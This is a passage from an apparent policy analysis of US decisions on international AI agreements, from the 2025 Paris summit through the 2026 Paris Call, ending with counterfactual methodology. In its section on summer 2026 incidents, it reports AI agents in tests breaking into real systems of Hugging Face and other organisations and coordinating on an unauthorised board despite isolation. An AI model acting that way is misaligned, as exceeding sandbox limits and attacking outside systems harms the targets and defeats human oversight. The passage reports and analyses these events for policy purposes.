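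Kratsios observed that governments had moved from meeting about AI safety to calling for AI action, and then to considering AI impact, and he called this "clearly a positive development". This bears directly on the cover argument, because no other American statement in the record comes as close to using France's change of name as a justification. But he said it a year after the refusal in Paris, at a summit whose text his government was about to sign, and he suspected that the changes were mostly cosmetic. He also credited Vance with the change of subject, although France had renamed the summit months before Vance took office. His remarks suggest that the opportunity agenda was useful to the administration afterwards, but they are poor evidence that it influenced the original decision.

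The United States could sign the New Delhi Declaration and still reject global governance without much contradiction. The text was mild, and the United States had little to gain by refusing it and could have hurt its efforts to sell American AI at the summit. Kratsios warned governments against international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination, and the declaration was closer to symbolic. The summit also gave him a large audience of potential customers. He announced a programme to fit foreign companies' products into American AI systems, volunteers to help poorer countries deploy the technology, and new financing for buyers, some of it through the World Bank. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the visit in the same terms. According to the Boston Global Forum's *Michael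 Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the United States and India also signed a partnership "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship" and the Pax Silica Declaration, which concerns the supply of chips and related hardware.

The administration did not object to the World Bank, which has nearly every country as a member and would help other countries buy American technology. Its objection to "global governance" therefore cannot have applied to all multilateral institutions.

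### Testing under another name

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which many people had expected Trump to close, was still testing models. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to look for malign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries.

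Four months after refusing to sign in Paris, the administration was funding work on some of the dangers in the Seoul ministers' statement, although Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. CAISI has since completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, its parent agency. Developers take part by agreement, as they did under Biden.

CAISI also stayed in the institute network. The UK government announced that members meeting in San Diego had dropped "safety" from the network's name and that Britain had become its coordinator. The United States was still listed among the ten members. The members later published practices and open questions for automated AI evaluations. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although CAISI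 did not yet have that name. The US government probably would not have claimed that role for CAISI if it were embarrassed by the network. NIST has also publicised a joint exercise between CAISI and the British institute.

Joint technical testing is the only one of the four kinds of cooperation set out at the start that continued, and it did so without support from any summit declaration. Its significance is less certain, because testers can agree on methods without sharing their results, and the network's publication is about methods. Still, US testers kept taking part after February 2025, which is evidence against the claim that the United States left AI risk cooperation that month.

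### The report that Washington would not back

The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio, who again chaired it, confirmed that the United States had declined to support it. American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department, named in the 2025 edition, did not explain the change.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. The 29 countries they name include China, India, France and Britain, but not the United States. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, did review the report.

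The United States' refusal to put its name to the report weakens the argument that a narrower text would have won American support in Paris. The report had already been narrowed since the previous year. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and with them most of the progressive themes, and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It also required very little of governments, since it made no policy recommendations and the advisory panel gave only technical feedback.

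But backing an expert report differs from signing a declaration, because the government endorses some 150 pages written by people it does not control. This report also had "AI Safety" in its title, a term the administration had just removed from the name of its own institute. The writers kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, and they presented their work as a complement to the UN's new scientific panel, which the United States was about to oppose. Any of these could have been the reason the United States did not endorse the report, or an official may have decided that endorsement was not worth the trouble. The comments on earlier drafts suggest that American experts were still interested in the contents.

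### Votes at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue that Kratsios later criticised. The United States did not force a vote on the AI text, though its diplomats were clearly prepared to oppose a text alone that day. At the same meeting they demanded a vote on an unrelated text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

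On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of members to the UN's AI panel. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Britain, which had also refused to sign the Paris statement, did not vote with it. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the UN's AI dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the organisation should stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel's job is to write a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it has no power to regulate. Since its subject is broad and its reports are harmless, the American objection was to the UN doing the work.

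Between these two decisions, on 1 December 2025, the United States voted against three weapons resolutions that the General Assembly adopted, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. One called for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. France and Britain also opposed it, so the American vote probably reflects the country's position as a nuclear power more than Trump's policies. Another dealt with autonomous weapons. The third concerned military AI in general and did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with only Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi joining the United States in opposition. After the disarmament committee approved the nuclear and military AI texts in November, Klare (2025) singled out Russian and American opposition in *U.S., Russia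 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

In their *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats said they opposed the third resolution because it could be a first step towards centralised control of AI and of American soldiers. They said they would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed engagement on military AI "outside the UN".

The same statement contains the best official support for the press accounts of the Paris refusal. In it, the diplomats also said they were "deeply disappointed" that a UN report on cyber security kept references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, which had "no place" there. The Paris statement refers to both. Until then, the evidence for the reported American dislike of such language had come largely from anonymous sources.

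Yet the United States joined the consensus on the cyber resolution, dissociating itself only from five passages of the underlying report. It could therefore accept a text containing language it disliked, even at the UN, when the subject was security and it saw some value in the result. A UN committee lets governments accept a text while rejecting parts of it, whereas a summit host usually asks them to sign the whole text or not at all. France might have lost the American signature partly because its statement offered no such option, although Washington doesn't seem to have valued anything in the Paris text enough for anyone to look for one.

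### Outside the United Nations

The offer to discuss military AI elsewhere was tested within three months, when Spain hosted a summit on the subject in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. It was the third in a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The hosts proposed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names and still does not include the United States.

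The United States had endorsed the texts of the two previous military summits, in 2023 and 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The third text was moderate. Governments left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for talks, both of which a commission of experts had recommended. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were still uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, which had been quarrelling over Greenland and other issues. Biden's government signed the first two texts and Trump's refused the third, so it is impossible to tell whether the firmer wording or the change of president led to the refusal.

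The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had more success in getting American agreement. At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, the United States joined the other members in a statement on AI and prosperity, mostly about helping governments and small firms adopt the technology and about its demand for energy. It was a modest opportunity agenda, with American allies in charge of the drafting and no UN process attached. The G7 met again at Evian in France in June 2026, days after Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Acting alone, an administration that had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" was now controlling who could use an advanced model.

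### What separates the accepted texts from the refused ones?

No text in the table would have bound the United States, so whether a text was binding does not explain any of these decisions. The administration may well have feared that voluntary principles would later become binding rules, and its diplomats said something like this about the UN resolution on military AI. But it still signed in New Delhi, where ministers took note of half a dozen sets of voluntary principles and platforms. Perhaps those were too vague to become rules.

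The role of the UN explains these decisions better. It is the reason American officials gave most often and most clearly, and it fits the votes on military AI and the scientific panel. It also fits the Paris statement, in which the signatories reaffirmed their support for the same panel and dialogue. But it doesn't explain every case. The United States tolerated the creation of the panel in August 2025 and joined the UN consensus on cyber security, and it refused the A Coruña principles and the safety report, which were not UN texts. A host who kept the UN out of a declaration would have removed one obstacle, but the United States might still have refused to sign.

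Whether the United States leads an agreement seems to affect its decision to join less than its government's talk of "dominance" would suggest. It accepted agreements at summits led by India in New Delhi and Canada at Kananaskis. It also stayed in the institute network, which it had created, after Britain became coordinator.

The two sides of the Paris dispute differ most on safety content, but how much a text said about danger does not by itself explain whether the United States accepted it. The prior-policy argument has some support, since the declarations the United States accepted contain almost nothing about severe danger and it refused to back the one document devoted to the subject. Yet it also accepted the institute network, which exists to measure what advanced models can do, and CAISI's own priorities include weapons. It rejected the UN panel even though the panel's mandate covers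 opportunities as well as risks.

The cases fit somewhat better with a different rule, that the administration accepted arrangements that left Americans to judge American AI and refused those that let outsiders judge it or set the standards. CAISI tests models itself and compares methods with its foreign counterparts, and the New Delhi arrangement involved no judging. The UN panel, the Geneva talks, the safety report and the A Coruña principles would all have given foreigners some basis for criticising American companies or soldiers. If the rule is right, the United States would have refused shared risk thresholds in Paris but might have accepted a statement that each government should test for biological weapons risks with its own institute. However, the rule does not explain what happened in August 2025, and it is easy to find such a rule when the outcomes are already known.

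The table also has fewer independent decisions than rows. The Assembly adopted the three weapons resolutions on the same day, and half the rows date from February 2026, when the same few officials were presumably working from the same instructions. The possible explanations are also hard to separate, because UN texts tend both to include development goals and gender equality and to give outsiders a say. Hosts also adapt to what happened at earlier summits. India had seen what happened in Paris, and if its diplomats wrote the declaration to suit Washington, the US signature is mainly evidence that they correctly guessed what Washington would accept.

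The most useful case would have been a short, voluntary statement by governments, outside the UN, that named only biological weapons and loss of control. The table contains no such statement. Within the same month, the United States refused the safety report, which is the closest in subject, and signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is the closest in form.

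## What happened when AI risk returned to the agenda in autumn 2026?

In September 2026 the United States again began discussing AI risk with a foreign government, China. Seven weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined a French meeting on the safety of advanced AI, but the United States did not sign the resulting text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. This meeting is the closest test of the dispute over the Paris summit, because the same host offered the same American president a text about the dangers that the summit's statement had left out. The test is imperfect because much else had changed in the 21 months since the summit.

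### The summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. Some broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates such models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. By late September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

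These events were much smaller than the catastrophes ministers had discussed at Bletchley. But shortly before the Paris summit, the French envoy Anne Bouverot could still say there was no evidence that AI systems could escape human control. By autumn 2026, an official could think loss of control was worth a meeting without believing any forecast about extinction.

Some people inside the companies were alarmed too. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi and Caputo, 2026), says the Trump administration "flatly rejected" the industry's calls for a slowdown because of the race against China. The Chinese foreign ministry also pushed back against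 these calls and warned of "fear-mongering".

Trump did accept that developers needed some checking. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Even so, the administration was now asking large companies to accept outside auditors, 19 months after Vance had suggested in Paris that such companies were seeking safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

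### Talks with China

Four days before meeting Chinese officials in New York, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks". He expected them to cover both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. On 20 September he proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The United States kept chip export controls out of the talks, although that was the subject China most wanted to reopen. Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

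Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later that week. The two governments agreed on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should always be "under human control". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI so much for global competition that they would find it very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

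In mid-November, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, was not yet working and that the two sides had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the previous week that the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems.

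That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. What it produced depends on who describes it.

- Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI-assisted military decisions and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
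- Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details or dates, as an NPR report on an Arizona station's website, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), pointed out.
- The Chinese government's summary had both sides promising greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi had also asked Trump to work with him to keep AI under human control, in the state news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

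None of these accounts includes a signed text or describes a working incident channel, which had been the most practical item on the agenda. The results from Shenzhen were therefore spoken promises by two leaders still in a dispute over chips. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

The Shenzhen promise about military decisions is vaguer than two measures the United States had rejected within the previous year, but it rests on much the same idea. The United States had declined to endorse the A Coruña principles, which included human responsibility for weapons, and had voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Those measures came from a large group of governments, while American officials accepted the idea behind the Shenzhen promise from one rival in a private meeting.

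Trump does not seem to have changed his mind about the large groups. On the day he met Xi, he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the remark matches what Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi.

### Did the incidents change American policy?

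The timing suggests that incidents helped put AI risk back on the agenda. The proposal to China came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and dealt with the same kind of event. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the American side intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. It would also be odd to propose an incident channel before any incident had occurred. The pattern may have recurred in November, when, according to NPR, Trump announced his guardrails amid growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

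But American policy had begun to move before July. Trump signed his order on voluntary oversight of advanced models in June, and Curi and Caputo write that at the G7 summit in Evian that month, the administration and the heads of AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. The trade talks also made it easier to add AI to the agenda, since Bessent was already negotiating with He over tariffs and rare earths.

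No American official seems to have named the break-ins as the reason for the proposal. Most likely, the break-ins turned a growing interest in the security side of AI into a specific request, and the trade talks provided an opportunity to make it. No account of the September talks credits Bletchley, Seoul or any other summit.

### The Paris Call

Macron held his meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, they included Bessent, leaders from eight countries besides France, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the list of participants included no European Union officials. Bessent therefore did not have to meet with representatives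 of the institution that Vance had attacked in 2025.

The Dutch government's website has the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would focus on misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains, and on the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), "including loss of control". They would also publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They recognised the institute network as a way to make results easier to compare.

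On responsibility, the signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Training and internal use were probably included because of the summer's attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack were part of a company's own test, so a rule about released products would not have covered them.

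Governments were more cautious about liability. They recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not promise to pass any. They committed to sharing information about incidents and to early warning, and saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in reporting serious cyber and control incidents quickly. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, who are to have confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

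The Paris Call is much closer than the Paris statement to what critics had wanted in February 2025, and it sets higher expectations for developers than Bletchley did. It still contains no risk thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted this lack of shared limits and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties.

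In July 2024 Bouverot did not want further voluntary commitments from companies, but 28 months later France was collecting them. The French presidency called the Paris Call the first text to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, since sixteen companies had made commitments in Seoul, which the Paris Call cites. As recently as September, France had not signed a call by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. This was probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris Call mentions with approval.

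### Nine states or six?

Stanciuc listed six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch list also has the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch government published its list on the morning of 10 November, hours before Stanciuc's article appeared, and stated that all nine had signed on 9 November, so late signing does not explain the difference. Stanciuc also counted ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, which is not among the nine on the Dutch list.

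Nine states is the better count, because the Dutch government was itself a signatory and is more likely to know who else signed than a reporter working from an early announcement. There is some doubt about the extra three, since the Dutch list consists of France and exactly the eight countries whose leaders attended, and could have been copied from an attendance list. Libnanews reported that the Finnish president confirmed his country's support, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

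If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the Paris Call, a safety text that dealt with national security, and the United States did not. In 2025, when Britain complained that the Paris statement neglected national security, some observers suspected it was simply following Washington. Signing such a text without the United States makes Britain's earlier explanation somewhat more believable.

Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July 2026 and treated AI as an emergency. On the day of the Paris meeting he thanked Macron for advancing cooperation on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Three weeks later, citing a letter from the AI Security Institute, he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns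 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His aims, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. Burnham's signature on the Paris Call is therefore weak evidence that his predecessor would have signed it, though his predecessor may have done so too.

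### Why did the United States not sign?

The US government does not seem to have explained why it did not sign, and no later American signature has been reported, although the text remains open to new signatories. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

Part of the reason may be procedural. The Dutch list consists of heads of state, heads of government and chief executives, and Bessent was none of these. The administration may have already decided against signing when it sent a cabinet member instead of the president. Bessent was also due in Shenzhen ten days later, and he may not have wanted to agree with the French on how to report incidents before settling it with the Chinese.

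A likely obstacle to an American signature was the Paris Call's promise of strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. The United States had a voluntary accord and a testing centre that works by agreement with companies, so signing would have committed Trump to something close to the regulation he had opposed since his campaign. The passage on liability would have been just as unwelcome. The wording that reportedly bothered American officials in 2025 cannot explain the decision not to sign, because the Call contains nothing about inclusion, gender, diversity or the environment and mentions the United Nations only once, in a reference to a Security Council meeting.

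The United States had accepted several of the same subjects elsewhere.

| Commitment in the Paris Call | Nearest American arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common methods for evaluating models | CAISI's work in the institute network, and Bessent's plan to share testing methods with China |
| Published findings in a shared repository | No known equivalent |
| Independent evaluation and internal oversight | White House Accord, with an external auditor and a board committee |
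| Reporting of serious incidents | Channel with China, not operational in mid-November |
| Binding standards under national oversight | No known equivalent |
| Clearer liability for large-scale harm | No known equivalent |

The administration was willing to compare methods, trade warnings and have companies hire auditors, but it had not agreed to enforce standards or to publish results for other governments to use. This is some further evidence of its earlier habit of accepting arrangements that left Americans to judge American AI. The companies' choices also fit this pattern. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

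### The declaration that Washington led

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA lists the ten signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, the American initiative on technology supply chains.

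Under the declaration, the signatories will work together to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI depends on. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, they will also set up working groups on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains and security. Vance had combined the same concerns in his Paris speech. The reported aims do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

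The administration was therefore willing to support some multilateral texts. It wrote one, gathered nine partners and expected more, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission. The State Department said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI [super intelligence] era alone". If the Dutch list is right, Britain and Japan signed both the French text on safety in Paris and the American text on security in San Francisco, so allies did not have to choose between them.

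### How different was November 2026?

| | February 2025 | November 2026 | Likely effect on an American signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Loss of control was mostly a forecast | AI agents had broken into real systems | Easier |
| The French text | No severe risks and almost no duties | Severe risks, and duties for states and developers | Easier on wording, harder on substance |
| American policy | Three weeks old, with no AI plan | Plan, testing centre and company accord in place | Easier to decide either way |
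| Britain | Did not sign | Signed, on the Dutch list | Easier |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Easier to refuse |
| US–China talks on AI | None announced | Dialogue under way | Easier to refuse |
| Setting | Summit with more than 1,000 participants | Meeting of about 50, many by video | Easier to refuse unnoticed |

Some of the changes favoured a signature and others worked against it, and nobody can estimate their net effect precisely. Of those that favoured it, the incidents probably matter most. A government that had just proposed an incident channel had more reason to sign a text about incidents than Vance's delegation did.

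This outcome counts against the stronger version of the cover argument, which holds that a safety text would have kept the United States in. France removed the vocabulary the United States had objected to and put catastrophic risk at the centre, at a time when the administration was worried about some of the same dangers, but the United States still did not sign. The weaker version, that a safety text makes leaving harder, is little better supported. The United States had to reject the Paris Call in front of Britain, Japan and Canada, and it seems to have done so by sending the treasury secretary and saying nothing.

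Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that a small meeting with an open-ended text puts less pressure on a government than a summit does, because there is no moment when the government visibly refuses. The Paris Call was also far more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration, so the American decision is weak evidence of how the United States would have responded to a short statement that only named the dangers.

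The prior-policy argument correctly predicts that the United States would not sign a safety-centred text in Paris, but it predicts the same for any date in Trump's term. It also does not easily explain the autumn proposal of an incident channel to the United States' main rival. An administration that had turned against all cooperation on AI risk in January 2025 would not have made that proposal. The argument's supporters can answer that the policy was that firm until real incidents changed it. That may be true, but if so, the September talks are weak evidence of what the White House would have accepted in February 2025. A narrower version of the argument holds up best, in which the administration had already turned against shared rules but not necessarily against all cooperation.

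Proponents of the cover argument can still claim that time was lost. The United States returned to government talks on AI danger 19 months after the Paris summit, when AI agents had already attacked Hugging Face. By mid-November it still had no working channel with China for reporting such attacks. A safety summit in 2025 might have started that work earlier, but the countries that signed in Seoul had treated incident monitoring only as a possible joint step, and China was not among them.

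## Could a different summit in February 2025 have won American agreement?

A summit built around shared thresholds would almost certainly have failed to win over the Trump administration. A short text on weapons and cyber attacks had a better chance, though probably still below 50%. Joint testing continued without the summit's help. These judgements can't be tested directly, but historians and political scientists have developed ways to distinguish well-reasoned counterfactuals from those chosen to suit an argument.

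### How to test a counterfactual

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who cannot run an experiment have only two ways to check whether one event caused another. They can look for real cases in which the supposed cause was missing, or they can imagine the same case without it. The later American decisions in New Delhi and at the UN are real cases, but each differs from Paris in several ways. Judging the effect of France's agenda therefore also requires imagining the Paris summit with a different agenda.

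Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (2020, first published in 1996) proposes six criteria for counterfactual arguments. According to the University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), under these criteria researchers should state exactly what changes and what should follow, and alter as few historical facts as possible. Their assumptions should be consistent with one another and with established theory, statistics, and other real cases.

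Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, explains what counts as a small change. One example is Archduke Franz Ferdinand surviving the 1914 assassination plot, which could easily have failed. Levy rejects a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 as an example because whatever made the country democratic would also have changed much else. Options that leaders seriously considered usually qualify, but Levy excludes those they rejected because they thought the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Changing such a choice would also require changing the leaders' aims.

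The imagined change has to be compatible with everything the researcher holds fixed. Fearon calls this requirement "cotenability", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The Turku post illustrates the difficulty with someone who would have eaten bread for breakfast if their children had finished the oatmeal. If the oatmeal had instead run out because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

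A hypothetical safety summit is useful for judging French influence only if it results from a change inside the French government that leaves American politics as they were. Macron choosing a different envoy would be such a change. If France had instead switched to safety because Trump's advisers asked for it, the American government would have been a different one, and its signature would not be evidence of French influence.

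Researchers then have to trace each step from the change to the outcome. Levy warns that long chains are weak, because the probability of the outcome is the product of the probabilities of the steps. He also asks whether a later event would have returned history to its original course, and quotes McGeorge Bundy, a US national security adviser, on the attack at Pleiku that preceded American escalation in Vietnam: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." An administration that signed in Paris would have had many later opportunities to leave, starting with the staff cuts reported at NIST that same month.

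Fearon argues that whether an event had to happen has no direct bearing on what it caused. To refute a counterfactual, a critic has to show that changing the event would have changed something else that affected the outcome. The objection that France would never have held a different summit is therefore not enough. France's willingness still matters, because a summit that no French government would have held was not a missed opportunity in any practical sense.

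A careful counterfactual can also lead to the outcome that actually occurred. Levy cites Frank Harvey's contested argument that Al Gore, had he won the US presidency in 2000, would probably have gone to war in Iraq as George W. Bush did.

Two biases make this question harder to answer. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely, so the later American refusals can make the one in Paris look inevitable. The wording of a question can have the opposite effect. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when more violent endings had all become impossible. The two questions logically have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when answering the second. People who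 ask whether a different summit could have worked are therefore likely to see more possibilities than people who ask when the American refusal became certain.

### Five possible summits

"A safety-focused summit" could mean several different events, and a claim about one of them may be false of another.

| Alternative | Could France have chosen it? | Would Washington have agreed? | Kind of cooperation served | Would American agreement have lasted? |
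|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same agenda, plus a paragraph on catastrophic risk | Yes, until late January | Very unlikely | Leaders naming the risk, without the United States | No agreement to last |
| 2. Full follow-through on Seoul, with thresholds | Only with different aims from mid-2024 | Almost certainly not | Shared thresholds | Very unlikely |
| 3. Short text on cyber and CBRN dangers among few states | Yes, as a side text | Possibly, but less likely than not | Leaders naming some of the risks, and a start on incident talks | Probably, on paper |
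| 4. No leaders' text, only work between institutes | Yes, at some cost in prestige | Probably | Joint testing | Yes, as it did in reality |
| 5. Summit before 20 January 2025 | Perhaps, with faster preparation | Yes, under Biden | Depends on the text | Testing probably, thresholds no |

### Adding a paragraph on catastrophic risk

This is the smallest change of the five, and France already had suitable wording. The Bletchley Declaration, which France and China had both signed, said that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Wildeford criticised the Paris signatories for failing to address this passage. France could have copied it without asking China to accept a new idea. The main limit was time, because the EU's national delegations endorsed the final text on 6 February and would have needed to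 see any addition before then.

The added paragraph would have left in place everything that Washington reportedly disliked. The text would still have included the signatories' promise to promote "the coordination of international governance", which Katz (2025) singled out in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, and the language on inclusion, the environment and the United Nations. A government that objects to several parts of a text is unlikely to sign it because the host has added another part, especially on a subject that government had reportedly asked France to leave out.

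A different summit could more plausibly have won Britain's signature, because a good paragraph on national security might have answered its complaint on that subject. The United States would then have been almost alone in refusing to sign, and the declaration would have named catastrophic risk.

Supporters of the cover argument would expect this to have made refusing more politically damaging. But some headlines already said that the United States had turned down a safety text, although the Paris statement hardly dealt with safety. Tech.co's was *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, and Semafor's described the statement the same way. The administration does not seem to have minded. Adding a paragraph that made those headlines accurate would have helped critics more than it would have troubled the White House.

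France could therefore have added the paragraph with little difficulty, and the other signatories would have continued to formally acknowledge catastrophic risk. The United States would very probably have made the same decision.

### Following through on Seoul

According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to define "red-lines" for AI at the Paris summit. Even the proposals ministers had hoped for would have taken a great deal of work. Wildeford writes that the companies' own commitments still lacked clear thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, the ability to detect when a model reaches them, and a plan for what to do next.

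Governments were not close to having these things. The institutes were still learning to measure general knowledge in the same way, so they could hardly have agreed by February on how much help with a biological weapon is too much. They might have agreed on a provisional list of capabilities to watch, without numerical thresholds.

This alternative also fails Levy's test of a small change. France set aside the thresholds because they conflicted with its industrial aims. A French government that wanted thresholds in July 2024 would have had different views on industry, and would probably have changed other parts of the summit too.

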